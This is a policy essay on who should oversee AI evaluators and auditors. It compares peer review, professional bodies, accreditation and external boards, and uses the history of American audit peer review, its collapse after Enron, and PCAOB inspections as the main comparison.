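# Self-regulation or an external oversight board: who should check AI evaluators and auditors

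## What AI assurance is and how its practitioners can be overseen

AI assurance means evaluating or verifying AI systems, or their developers' practices, so that other people can rely on the result. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool, an insurer pricing a policy or a government worried about a new model may want it. Developers do some of this work themselves, and outside organisations of two broad kinds do the rest. AI evaluators test what a model can do or how it behaves, while AI auditors check a system or its developer against claims, standards or law. "Assessor" covers both.

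AI assurance is a young trade. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government counted more than 520 companies in a British market worth about £1 billion in 2024, and conceded that the quality of what they sell is unclear. So somebody has to check the assessors. Their own profession can do it through rules and discipline, or an outside body can do it with the power to inspect their work and punish them.

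### Testing a model and verifying a claim

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, found that people in the field use "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, although "auditing" and "assurance" usually imply some independence from the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers tighter definitions. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. An audit is a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technology and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard.

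METR, a nonprofit that assesses the most advanced AI models, has estimated "time horizons" for several of Anthropic's Claude models. It gives a model programming tasks that take people known amounts of time, and works out how long a task can get before the model fails about half the time. This is an example of evaluation, because METR produced the number itself and another team with the tasks and the model could run the test again.

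METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. METR drew on a version of the report with five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public one, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's main task was to judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions.

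Such a review is an audit only in a loose sense. Brundage and colleagues count an earlier METR review of an Anthropic report among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, but they acknowledge that work at this level would not qualify as an audit in some other fields. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of integrated AI systems, found the same weakness in published research. It set three conditions for an audit: an independent auditor, systematic use of a standard, and attention to the risks of the whole system. Most of the audits lacked an outside auditor, and over 66% were concepts or proposals. The review concluded that the work looked more like evaluation than auditing.

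Buck Shlegeris, of the research organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence, and doubts that the same organisation should always do both, because they require different skills. Shlegeris also expects outsiders to generate only a small part of the facts that matter to a risk analysis, with the company reporting the rest. If that is right, much of the public's assurance will come from assessors who analyse a company's own evidence. Checking their work is harder than repeating a test, because the overseer needs the assessors' working papers and often the company's confidential information.

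### Why a reader cannot judge the work

In November 2026 METR published a study, based on unusually deep access, of how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers of other evaluations are often told less. Brundage and colleagues found that developers' published descriptions of new models sometimes leave out an evaluator's methods, or even its name.

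Some of this secrecy is defensible. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues that parts of its safety work would help malicious actors and other parts are commercially sensitive, but that outside evaluators can study both and publish reasoned conclusions. Shlegeris calls this "evidence-laundering", but insists that the term is not an insult. A report does this when its conclusion rests on facts that it does not state. Readers must then trust the assessor's judgement, with little information to help them decide whether they should.

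The company under assessment, or auditee, often chooses and pays its assessor, which creates the auditee-pays conflict. An assessor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a company that finds its assessor too strict can hire another. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, compare this arrangement with credit ratings before 2008. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and if one agency refused to give the top grade, the bank could try another. Securities built on risky mortgages carried top ratings until the housing market collapsed.

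Paying assessors some other way would reduce their conflict of interest but leave much of it in place. Developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes in a review of earlier research, and outsiders who probe a model uninvited risk losing access or facing legal threats. An evaluator that will need access to future models therefore has a motive to stay on good terms with the developer, whoever pays for the work. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that developers neither own nor govern their evaluators, and that no reward depend on the findings. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the Forum's more detailed independence rules miss pending job offers and cannot address the hope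 of being invited back. The second objection is hard to answer while developers can choose who gets access.

Insurers, a pool run by a regulator, or a levy on the whole industry could in principle fund audits instead. Brundage and colleagues list these options but don't recommend any of them yet, because there is so little evidence on how they perform. The little evidence they cite includes an experiment with the auditors of polluting firms in India.

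Bad assurance work is dangerous because it is hard to detect from the final report. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for a three-week evaluation, in which the assessor "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". A skilled team that tested the model hard could write that sentence, but so could a team that asked only a few careless questions. Readers could not tell the two reports apart until somebody used the model in an attack, which would be too late to prevent the harm. To catch the careless team earlier, someone other than the reader has to examine the records of the evaluation.

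### Five ways to oversee assessors

The five main candidates for overseeing AI assurance practitioners differ in who writes the rules, who reviews the work, who can impose penalties and who pays. The table shows the usual arrangement for each, though real schemes mix them.

| Form of oversight | Sets standards | Inspects | Punishes | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | The profession | Another firm in the profession | The profession's association, by requiring fixes or ending membership | The firm under review |
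| Professional body | The body, through a code and entry requirements | The body, mostly after complaints | The body, up to expelling a member | Members, through fees |
| Accreditation | Standards organisations | The accreditor | The accreditor, by withdrawing recognition | The assessor seeking accreditation |
| Oversight board | The board, often subject to government approval | The board's own staff | The board, through fines and bans | Audited companies, through a compulsory levy |
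| Direct government evaluation | The government | Government staff, who test the AI system themselves | A regulator, where the law gives it power | Taxpayers |

In peer review, one firm examines another firm's work and quality controls. Its main advantage is that the reviewer understands the work, but the reviewer may also be a friend or rival of the firm, or expect to be reviewed by it the following year. American accountants relied on this method for a quarter of a century, while AI assessors have barely begun to use it. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's systems, but both are developers, and no assessor's work was under review. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people specialise in evaluating the safety of frontier models, the most capable ones, so it would take some effort to find a reviewer who doesn't already know the people under review.

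A professional body mainly oversees individuals. It writes a code of conduct, decides who may join and disciplines members who break the rules. In 2025 the UK government chose to work towards one, starting with a consortium that would write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. Professional certification or registration might follow. Certification would recognise expertise that a person has developed in a subject, while registration would mean an authority checking existing skills and experience against professional standards. The government thought it was too early to set up a regulated body. Until there is one, assessors who ignore the code will face few consequences.

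Accreditation is formal recognition that an organisation is competent, impartial and consistent in a specified kind of assessment. The national accreditor in Britain is UKAS. Under its AI scheme, certification bodies check companies' systems for managing AI against an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS checks the certification bodies against another, ISO/IEC 17021-1, partly by watching them at work. In September 2025 seven bodies were near the end of the first round and 12 more were waiting. The scheme is limited because a company can manage its AI in an orderly way and still release a dangerous model. The UK government also considered a quality mark for single procedures, such as a bias audit, but worried that a mark would imply agreement on best practice where none exists.

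An oversight board is a body outside the profession that registers auditors, inspects a selection of their audits and punishes poor work. The best-known example is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which has overseen the auditors of American listed companies since 2003. Such a board differs from most accreditors in that auditors cannot opt out and keep the same clients, and its inspectors can review a finished audit even if nobody has complained about it. The board is funded by a levy, so it does not depend on the goodwill of the firms it inspects. However, the auditor still has a conflict of interest, because the audited company hires and pays it.

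Governments can evaluate AI models themselves, without a private assessor. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. Developers pay no fee, but they have taken part voluntarily, so access has depended on their consent. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that most governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and they dislike concentrating so much power over AI in one institution. They prefer private auditors working under public supervision. That seems the stronger position for routine assurance, though it is weaker where the evidence involves national security and only the state can see all of it.

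Peer review and professional bodies are forms of self-regulation. Accreditation can be self-regulation or external oversight, depending on who runs it and whether the law requires it. California's 2026 scheme, under which a state agency designates qualified assessors, is close to a public version of accreditation. There are also hybrids. Kalkar and colleagues point to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which can order a regulated firm to undergo a review by a "skilled person". Either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays in both cases. A reform could therefore change who appoints the assessor without changing who pays, or the reverse.

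### Why financial auditing is the main comparison

Financial auditors have worked under both self-regulation and an outside board, so their history is the best available evidence on what the change achieves. Their work is also similar to AI assurance, in that outsiders paid by a company read its confidential records, test its statements and publish an opinion that other people rely on. *Financial Assurance* (2024), by the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, calls the financial system the "obvious referent" for AI assurance. The accounting firm PwC told the agency that financial reporting offered AI "a valuable skeleton". PwC sells audits and might hope to sell more, but the agency itself judged the structure relatively effective, while acknowledging its critics.

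The comparison with financial auditing suits AI auditors better than AI evaluators. A financial auditor reviews claims that management has already certified, much as METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report. An evaluator that runs experiments on a model is more like a laboratory. Kalkar and colleagues look to forensic science for ways to establish whether a test can support the conclusions people draw from it.

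The chief limit of the comparison is that financial auditors judge accounts against settled standards, which AI safety lacks. In the United States, accounting standards govern what a listed company must report, and auditing standards govern how the auditor must check the accounts. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private nonprofit, writes the accounting standards, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, recognises them as authoritative. The PCAOB sets the auditing standards with the Commission's approval. An inspector can check an audit file against both sets of standards.

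Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI, and Kalkar and colleagues add that there are not yet any criteria or institutions for accrediting evaluators. AI models can also change soon after they are assessed. A financial auditor checks last year's accounts, which stay the same, but a developer can alter a model within days of an assessment and make the finding misleading. Krywko reports in "Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?" (*Scientific American*, September 2026) that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

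One way around the gap is to test developers against their own safety claims. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, proposes assessments that aim to verify or falsify those claims. This gives the auditor something definite to test only if the claim itself is definite, and Brundage and colleagues found that companies' statements about the effectiveness of their safeguards were often vague. A developer that promises very little would also pass such an assessment easily.

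Kalkar and colleagues propose that overseers start with what they can already check, such as an assessor's expertise and documented quality controls, and require validated methods as they become available. Under this approach, an inspector could establish that an evaluator ran the tests it described on the model it named and disclosed its conflicts of interest. Whether those tests were appropriate and sufficient would still be a matter of expert opinion.

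## Peer review among American auditors, 1977 to 2002

For decades after Congress first required listed companies to publish audited accounts, nobody outside the profession routinely checked the auditors. At Senate hearings in the early 1930s, Senator Alben Barkley asked Colonel Arthur Carter, the accountants' representative, who audited them. Carter answered, "Our conscience." Charles Niemeier, a member of the PCAOB, retold the exchange in *Independent Oversight of the Auditing Profession* (2007), a speech arguing that self-regulation had failed in America and would fail elsewhere.

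The arrangement came under attack in the 1970s. The Penn Central railway went bankrupt in the largest American collapse since the 1930s, and its accounts had not shown how dire its position was. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated its auditor, Peat Marwick, and found many signs in the firm's files that clients were deceiving investors. The public also learned that auditors had missed secret bribes that many companies had paid to foreign officials. Senator Lee Metcalf and Representative John Moss then each led a congressional inquiry. *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016), a review of 47 studies, reports that one subcommittee wanted government inspections, run by the SEC, Congress's own audit office or a new agency. The idea never won a majority, but the profession saw that it had to respond.

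In 1977 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) offered self-regulation as an alternative to legislation. It created an SEC Practice Section for firms that audited listed companies and required members to undergo a review by fellow accountants every three years. A Public Oversight Board, whose members did not practise as auditors, would oversee the section on the public's behalf. John Burton, the SEC's chief accountant when the profession was planning these reforms, predicted that people would see peer review as "mutual back scratching" and doubted that a part-time board could replace regulation by law.

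Membership was voluntary at first, and many firms stayed out. Large firms tended to favour compulsory review and small ones opposed it. After more corporate frauds in the 1980s, the SEC threatened to start its own inspections. In January 1988, at the second attempt, AICPA members voted to make review compulsory. Firms with SEC clients soon had to join the Practice Section, which published its review reports. In both 1977 and 1988, the profession tightened its rules when the government was threatening to oversee auditors itself.

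By 2001 the section had about 1,200 member firms, which audited some 17,000 public companies. Their dues funded the Public Oversight Board, which had no power to make them pay. According to the board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002), its independence depended on its power to set its own budget and choose its own members and staff.

### One review from start to finish

A firm due for review chose its own reviewer. It could ask the AICPA to assemble a team, use an association of accounting firms, or hire another firm directly. Of the 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003 that Hilary and Lennox (2005) collected for *The credibility of self-regulation*, 914 were done by another firm, 73 by associations and 14 by AICPA teams. The AICPA prohibited two firms from reviewing each other, and Hilary and Lennox found no case of it. But a firm that picked and hired its own reviewer created the same conflict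 of interest as a company that pays its own auditor.

The reviewers then decided which offices to visit and which audits to sample. They normally left out any audit involved in a lawsuit, probably because the AICPA had no legal power to keep investigative files confidential and a plaintiff might have obtained their notes. As a result, the reviewers did not examine many of the audits most likely to have gone wrong.

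A separate AICPA body, the Quality Control Inquiry Committee, was supposed to fill the gap. Firms had 30 days to tell it about any lawsuit alleging a deficient audit of an SEC-registered company. The committee asked whether the allegations pointed to a weakness in the firm's controls, but did not decide who was at fault in the case. It did not meet the people who did the audit, and it only occasionally read their working papers, the files in which auditors record what they checked.

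Peer reviewers tested a firm's quality controls and did not repeat its audits. They read the working papers for a sample of audits and interviewed staff to judge whether the controls were well designed and whether the firm followed them. The controls covered independence from clients, hiring and training, the choice of clients, the conduct of audits and the firm's monitoring of itself. A favourable report gave no assurance about any particular audit.

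After a closing meeting with the firm's managers, the reviewers issued a single opinion on the whole firm. An unmodified opinion was a pass, though it could come with a list of weaknesses that were significant but not serious. A modified opinion meant serious weaknesses, and an adverse opinion meant very serious ones. In one adverse opinion, the reviewers reported that five of the six audits they examined were substandard.

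The AICPA's Peer Review Committee, made up entirely of accountants, considered each report along with the firm's written response. The oversight board's staff also examined every review, some much more closely than others. In the 2000–2001 season they went on site for 48 of the smaller reviews, read all the working papers for another 99, and read the report and selected working papers for 221 more. Each report then went into a public file.

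If the committee thought a firm's proposed remedies were too weak, it could ask for more. Between 1978 and June 2001, it brought forward the next review in 55 cases. In 137 cases, it had the firm hire an outside consultant, for example to check financial statements before release. A firm that refused could lose its membership. In December 2001, the section voted to expel a firm that had received an adverse report in 1999 and had not made the changes it agreed to.

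### What the opinions were worth

Peer review had merits beyond the reviewers' familiarity with the work. Charles Bowsher, the oversight board's last chairman, asked the Senate in March 2002 to replace the whole system, but he credited the early reviews with major improvements in quality controls at large and small firms.

Reviewers found fault with more than half of the 1,001 firms in Hilary and Lennox's sample. Only 41 received a modified or adverse opinion, but another 507 passed with at least one weakness listed. The opinions listed 1,125 weaknesses, 63% of which concerned the way firms carried out audits. Hilary and Lennox read the firms' response letters and found none that disputed its report, which they take as a sign that the weaknesses were real. But firms would also have had little reason to dispute the reports if reviewers listed only weaknesses that the firms paying them would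 accept.

Hilary and Lennox mainly tested whether companies acted on the opinions. If peer review had been a charade, companies choosing an auditor should have ignored it. They counted the SEC clients that each firm gained and lost through dismissals in the 12 months after its opinion. Firms with a clean opinion, meaning a pass with no weaknesses, gained 3.5% on average. Firms that passed with weaknesses lost 0.3%, and firms with modified or adverse opinions lost 6.8%.

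Two further checks count against the possibility that clients already knew which auditors were bad and were leaving anyway. The opinions had no significant relation to client changes in the year before they came out. Clients also responded to weaknesses they could not have seen, such as poor internal controls, and not to those they could have. The evidence is limited because Hilary and Lennox used their own judgement to decide which weaknesses were visible to clients, and because the 6.8% loss is based on 41 firms, of which 12 had a net loss of clients, two had a net gain and 27 had no net change.

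Companies could have trusted opinions that were wrong. Casterella, Jensen and Knechel (2009), in *Is Self-Regulated Peer Review Effective at Signaling Audit Quality?*, came closer to testing accuracy. They used an insurance company's files to compare peer-review findings with malpractice claims alleging auditor negligence. The findings helped to predict the claims, and some kinds of finding were particularly useful. A claim does not prove that an audit was bad, but it is evidence from outside the profession's own reviewers. Hilary and Lennox also found that firms with clean opinions were less likely to have clients that the SEC had cited for misleading accounts, although the SEC may have used the opinions to decide whom to investigate. Lennox and Pittman (2010) found that the PCAOB used the old reports to target weaker firms in its first inspections, so it evidently saw some value in them.

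Other research is more mixed. Löhlein's review includes a 1997 study by Rollins and Bremser, which found that reviewed firms were less likely to receive SEC sanctions, and a 1994 study by O'Keefe and colleagues, which found no significant link between taking part in peer review and breaking professional standards. In a 1993 survey of auditors by McCabe and colleagues, almost all respondents thought that peer review helped firms comply with standards, but nearly half doubted that it made auditors more likely to catch material misstatements.

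The most damaging evidence concerns the choice of reviewer. Anantharaman (2012), in *Comparing self-regulation and statutory regulation*, compared firms' peer reviews with their later PCAOB reports. Peer reviews tended to be more favourable than PCAOB reports when firms chose their own reviewers, and also when the reviewers probably had earlier ties to the firm. Reviewers who knew the relevant industry were less likely to be more lenient than the PCAOB, and reviewers from the same area tended to be harsher than it. The PCAOB is an imperfect benchmark, since Anantharaman also found that its reports on firms inspected later tended to be more favourable than their peer reviews.

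Hilary and Lennox had found that reviewers were tougher on nearby competitors. They worried that reviewers with no competitive stake were too soft, and that clients might have mistaken the resulting clean opinions for evidence of quality. Anantharaman's analysis suggests another explanation, that local reviewers knew more about the firm. Both explanations could be true, and under either one a firm could have improved its chances of an easy review by hiring a non-specialist from out of town. Löhlein reports that firms were indeed more likely to change reviewers after a modified or adverse opinion.

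Some firms also influenced what their reviewers saw. In a 2006 survey about loopholes, described by Löhlein, Russell and Armitage found that almost half of the audit firms admitted working on selected files before handing them to the reviewer. A fifth had been able to choose which audits the reviewer would see, and most of those firms chose audits that were unlikely to cause trouble.

This evidence is mainly about small firms. The median firm in Hilary and Lennox's sample had 25 staff and one SEC client. Only seven were national firms, and the results barely changed without them. Hilary and Lennox left out Andersen because its review ended as the Enron scandal was beginning. Peer review probably gave companies useful information about small auditors they might hire, but the studies cannot show that it worked for the handful of firms that audited America's largest companies, where most investors'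 money was.

The record there looks worse. Niemeier claimed in a PCAOB speech that in 25 years no major firm received an adverse or qualified report. This is nearly right, but in the 2001–2002 season Ernst & Young gave a modified report to McGladrey & Pullen, which Hilary and Lennox count as a national firm. The reason was that McGladrey had not checked audits closely enough in some practices it had recently absorbed. None of the deficient audits involved an SEC-registered company, and McGladrey was much smaller than the "Big Five" (Andersen, Deloitte & Touche, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers).

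### The breakdown, 2000 to 2002

In December 1999 the SEC's chief accountant, Lynn Turner, asked the oversight board to examine whether firms were obeying the independence rules, which among other things restrict auditors' investments in their clients. The board agreed. Early in January 2000 the SEC released the results of PwC's inquiry into its own staff, which had found more than 8,000 violations of varying seriousness. The worry was that similar inquiries at the other large firms would find the same.

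The board began preparing special reviews to find out. On May 3, 2000 the SEC Practice Section told the board that it would not pay for them, and the work stopped. Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary and the board's longest-serving member, called this "the worst incident in my 17 years". In June the SEC and the Big Five agreed that the board would conduct narrower reviews, but those never took place either. The board asked the firms for documents in July 2001 and still did not have them in January 2002, and it could not get the firms to sign a confidentiality agreement.

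Meanwhile, the Panel on Audit Effectiveness, which the board had appointed at the SEC's request, was finishing a broad study of auditing. Known as the O'Malley Panel after its chairman, it reported in August 2000. It found that the self-regulatory bodies had too few public members, no unified leadership and poor communication with the SEC and one another. It also considered the quality control standards so general that a firm with weak practices could still pass its review. The panel did not propose a new regulator, partly because its members thought Congress was unlikely to create one.

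*The Accounting Profession* (2002), a study by GAO, the audit office of Congress, traced how the profession responded to the panel's advice. The profession adopted much of it but rejected some parts that would have reduced its control. The panel wanted reviewers to treat the oversight board, rather than the firm under review, as their main client, but the AICPA declined. The panel also wanted the board to have sole authority over its budget and the profession to be obliged to pay. Instead, the board's new charter of February 2001 capped its spending at $5.2 million a year unless the AICPA and the Practice Section agreed to more.

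The cap was over 50% higher than the board's regular budget, and the board told GAO that it had enough money for its wider duties. But special investigations were the most likely reason the board would need more, and the profession had just shown that it would cut off money for an investigation it disliked.

Deloitte conducted Andersen's regular peer review in 2001. In November, less than a week before the closing meeting, Andersen's client Enron announced that it would restate four years of audited accounts. Investors soon sued Andersen, and Deloitte extended its review. It sampled audits from Andersen's Houston office, which it had not previously selected and which was mainly responsible for Enron. It also examined Andersen's policies and training on the subjects behind the restatement, including special purpose entities, the separate companies and partnerships that Enron used to keep debt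 off its balance sheet. Deloitte then checked how auditors in Houston and three other offices had handled those subjects. It did not review the Enron audits, because they were in litigation.

The oversight board's staff spent about 700 hours watching Deloitte's review of Andersen, compared with just over 400 on Ernst & Young's in the same season. They visited most of the offices that Deloitte visited, read its papers and agreed with its decision to issue an unmodified report. Andersen therefore passed, although the report came with a letter of comments and so was not clean in Hilary and Lennox's strict sense.

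Andersen could pass peer review within weeks of Enron's announcement, so investors could learn very little from a pass about the audits they cared about. Deloitte's opinion may still have been right in a narrow sense, because Deloitte was judging firm-wide controls, and a firm with decent controls can produce a terrible audit.

On January 17, 2002, the SEC's new chairman, Harvey Pitt, proposed a different oversight body after private talks with the AICPA and the Big Five. The existing board had asked to join the talks but was excluded. Three days after Pitt's proposal, the board's members voted to disband, and it closed on May 1. Bowsher compared the decision to an auditor resigning from a client over a fundamental disagreement.

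Before it closed, the board gave Congress a plan to replace it with an institute that would have a legal mandate, subpoena power and compulsory funding from listed companies. Each year, the institute's own staff would review every firm with more than 100 public clients, and they could examine any audit. Smaller firms would still undergo peer review, but the institute would choose and pay the reviewer. This was a shrewd compromise, because it would have kept the expertise of practising auditors for the smaller firms, where peer review had the best record, while preventing those firms from choosing friendly reviewers.

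In May 2002 GAO told the Senate Banking Committee that the self-regulatory system was "broken" and that only a new body created by law could fix it. Then an even larger accounting fraud came to light at WorldCom, another Andersen client. In July Congress almost unanimously passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which ended self-regulation for the auditors of listed companies and gave the PCAOB power to inspect and discipline those auditors, whatever their size. Peer review continued for firms with only private clients.

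### What the system missed and what it could not punish

Peer reviewers had to examine independence at every firm, but PwC's independence violations came to light only through an internal investigation. Independence accounted for only 56 of the 1,125 weaknesses in Hilary and Lennox's sample. Niemeier faults reviewers for accepting too readily that the problems they found were isolated, and finds this unsurprising because they faced the same kind of review themselves. Audit firms also told Russell and Armitage that a review every three years left a two-year window for substandard work.

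In other cases the profession knew something was wrong but could do little about it. The Quality Control Inquiry Committee summarised 177 of its closed cases and found indications of fraud by the client's management in 65. In 34 of those 65, it also questioned whether the auditors had done enough. It asked the AICPA's ethics division to investigate, or to consider investigating, in 57 of the 177 cases.

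Ethics cases moved slowly. The AICPA's ethics division waited for any lawsuit or regulatory action to finish, which generally took two or three years, and its own investigation typically took another 18 months. It could not compel anyone to testify or hand over documents, and it could not talk to the company whose accounts were in question. The heaviest penalty was expulsion from the AICPA. Only state boards could revoke an accountant's licence, and GAO reported that some of them lacked the resources to investigate properly. The AICPA kept its proceedings confidential, so the public sometimes could not tell whether it had imposed a penalty.

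The profession tried to close this gap. From January 2001, when the ethics division put off a case, the firm had to choose between removing the partner responsible, taking that partner off public-company audits and imposing extra supervision. By March 2002 the rule had applied to three of the 23 cases closed under it. A partner could also avoid it by moving to a firm outside the Practice Section.

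Tougher penalties alone would not have changed the result of Andersen's peer review, because Deloitte never read the Enron files. Reading them would have required a different rule on litigated audits, and probably legal protection for the reviewers' notes. Even if Deloitte had read the files and found the audits deficient, the profession would have left discipline of the responsible auditors to its ethics division, which would have waited for the lawsuits to end.

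## How the American oversight board inspects auditors and what it has found

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave the PCAOB's inspectors two protections that Andersen's peer reviewers lacked. An audit firm cannot limit or influence which of its audits the inspectors examine. Inspection records are also privileged, so inspectors can write down what is wrong with an audit without supplying evidence to anyone suing the firm.

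The SEC appoints the board's five members. Exactly two must be current or former certified public accountants, so accountants cannot form a majority. The SEC also approves the board's rules, standards and budget, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Effective Regulations Underpin the Auditing Profession*. A former board member, writing for the Cato Institute in 2026, complains that too few of the members and the staff who write standards have recent auditing experience, especially with new technology. This lack of experience is a drawback of keeping the profession from running its own regulator.

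The board largely avoided this problem by hiring auditors as inspectors. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors*, it looked for people with at least nine to 12 years of experience, and three former partners of Big Five firms drew up the first inspection programme. "We don't want zealots, but we don't want pussycats either," said William McDonough, the chairman at the time. In 2003 a team of 20 examined 16 audits, four from each of the "Big Four" firms that remained after Andersen collapsed. In 2004 the board carried out full inspections of the nine largest firms and 91 smaller ones.

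Listed companies and investment funds pay for the board through a compulsory fee based on their market value. In the first year, about 62% of them paid $1,000 or less, while the largest 1,000 paid about 87% of the total. The latest annual fee totals $306 million, according to Canadian Accountant. Audit firms therefore cannot stop an investigation by refusing to pay for it, as the profession did to the Public Oversight Board in 2000. But the SEC can still restrict the budget, so the board depends on the government in power rather than on the profession.

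The board's main powers are to register audit firms, set auditing standards, inspect firms' work and discipline them. Registration makes the other powers effective because, since October 22, 2003, it has been illegal for an unregistered American firm to audit a listed company. The board had registered 598 firms by that date and now oversees about 1,500. Inspectors can refer serious cases to the board's enforcement division, but a criticism in an inspection report is not a finding of misconduct and does not automatically lead to a penalty.

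### Inspecting Deloitte in 2025

The board inspects a firm every year if the firm regularly audits more than 100 companies, and at least once every three years if it audits fewer. In 2025 its staff inspected 143 firms and examined parts of 780 audits, according to *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026).

The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), for example, covers 64 of the firm's audits, mostly of accounts for 2024. Inspectors picked 48 because of risk, such as when the accounting was difficult, and 12 at random. A "target team" that studies particular topics, including audit work that firms send to offshore service centres, reviewed the other four.

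Firms have some time to tidy their files before inspectors arrive. Under the rules that applied to these audits, a firm had 45 days after releasing its opinion to assemble its final working papers. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) explains that the board has since cut this to 14 days, partly to leave less time for improper changes.

Inspectors review selected parts of an audit rather than repeating it. They choose the parts that seem most complex or most likely to contain errors, read the working papers for those parts and interview the people who did the work. At Deloitte they looked at revenue in 51 of the 64 audits and at inventory in 22. In a 2020 speech, *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*, J. Robert Brown, then a PCAOB board member, said that fieldwork on an audit takes between a few days and a few weeks.

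When inspectors suspect a deficiency, they first discuss it with the firm and may ask for more documents. If they are still not satisfied, they describe the problem in a "comment form", and the firm can reply in writing. According to the PCAOB's *Inspection Procedures*, the board's staff then consider the reply and decide whether the matter belongs in the inspection report.

The firm has two more chances to object. After receiving a draft of the report, it has 30 days to dispute the findings, and the board can change them. After the board issues the final version, the firm has up to 30 days to ask the SEC to review it before publication. George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, describes these steps in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The public learns nothing about findings that the board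 drops at the draft stage.

Part I.A of the published report on Deloitte lists audits in which the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion. It included three of the 64 audits inspected. The deficiency rate is the share of audits listed in this section, so it was 5%. Inspectors had picked all three audits because of their risk.

Two of the three cases involved internal controls, the checks a company uses to keep its accounts accurate, such as requiring a second person to approve a payment. For many larger companies, the auditor gives an opinion on these controls as well as on the accounts. At a seller of consumer staples, Deloitte had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices some business units used to record revenue. Because it had relied on the controls when deciding how many sales to check in one of those units, its sample there was also too small. At a financial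 company, Deloitte had not tested controls over the contract dates that determined when some revenue was recorded.

In the remaining case, Deloitte had itself identified a risk of fraud in a materials company's revenue, but its auditors used the company's own report on customer discounts without checking that it was accurate. They also had no reasonable basis for the assumptions behind their estimate of unpaid bills. None of the three companies had corrected its accounts as a result of the inspection.

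Two other sections of the report cover faults that do not affect the deficiency rate. Part I.B lists breaches of other rules, such as failing to ask a client's audit committee (the directors who oversee the audit) about the risk of fraud. The board added this section in 2020, after leaving such breaches out of its public reports for 15 years.

Part I.C covers independence. Deloitte told inspectors that it had found 110 possible breaches of the independence rules in 12 months, involving 67 companies. Thirty-four were investments in audit clients, and 21 of those involved someone on an audit team. Deloitte and the other auditors involved decided that none of the breaches had impaired their objectivity. The inspectors found a dozen, mostly services that an audit committee had not approved in advance. So even under outside inspection, most of what the public learns about independence comes from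 the firm's own monitoring, and a firm that monitors badly will find fewer breaches to report.

### Secret findings and unnamed companies

Part II of an inspection report contains any criticisms of the firm's quality controls, such as poor supervision or weak checks on staff investments. These flaws matter more than a fault in a single audit because they could affect every client. But the Act forbids the board from publishing the criticisms unless the firm fails to fix the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report.

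The threat of publication gives firms a strong reason to act. In October 2011, Deloitte became the first Big Four firm to have some of its Part II published. Robert Kueppers, a senior partner, recalled that the firm called clients beforehand to warn them and recommitted to spending on technology and training. By 2014 the board had published at least one Part II for each of the Big Four.

In 2024 the PCAOB decided whether firms had fixed the problems described in 101 inspection reports. In about 34% of these decisions, it found that the firm had not fixed at least one problem. In September 2026 it published further portions of two older reports because problems described in them had not been fixed.

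The 12-month delay that gives firms this incentive also prevents investors from distinguishing a firm with good controls from one that the board has severely criticised in private. If the criticised firm makes the repairs in time, investors never learn of the criticism. The board withholds more than the Act requires. It leaves almost all discussion of quality controls out of the public part of its reports because it worried that describing a firm's controls without mentioning their defects would mislead readers.

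The board also hides the names of the companies whose audits were deficient, calling them "Issuer A", "Issuer B" and so on. Patty Thompson, who helped design the reports, said the board could not disclose confidential business information and did not want to move share prices. Brown argued for naming the companies, or at least for listing every company whose audit the board had inspected. Brown thought the harm to companies would be negligible, and audit firms would work harder to avoid deficiencies that the public could connect to a particular client.

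Brown's argument is strongest for audit committees. They choose the auditor and could act on a finding without any announcement to the market, but they may never hear of it because the audit firm can choose whether to tell them.

### Deficiency rates from 2003 to 2025

Results from the early years are hard to compare with recent ones. *Report Card for Auditors* (Wolosky, 2007) described 439 inspection reports on smaller firms, of which 124 identified no deficient audit work and no concern about quality controls. Inspectors therefore found problems at 72% of the firms, but this is a share of firms, not audits, and some of these firms may have had only one bad audit among several.

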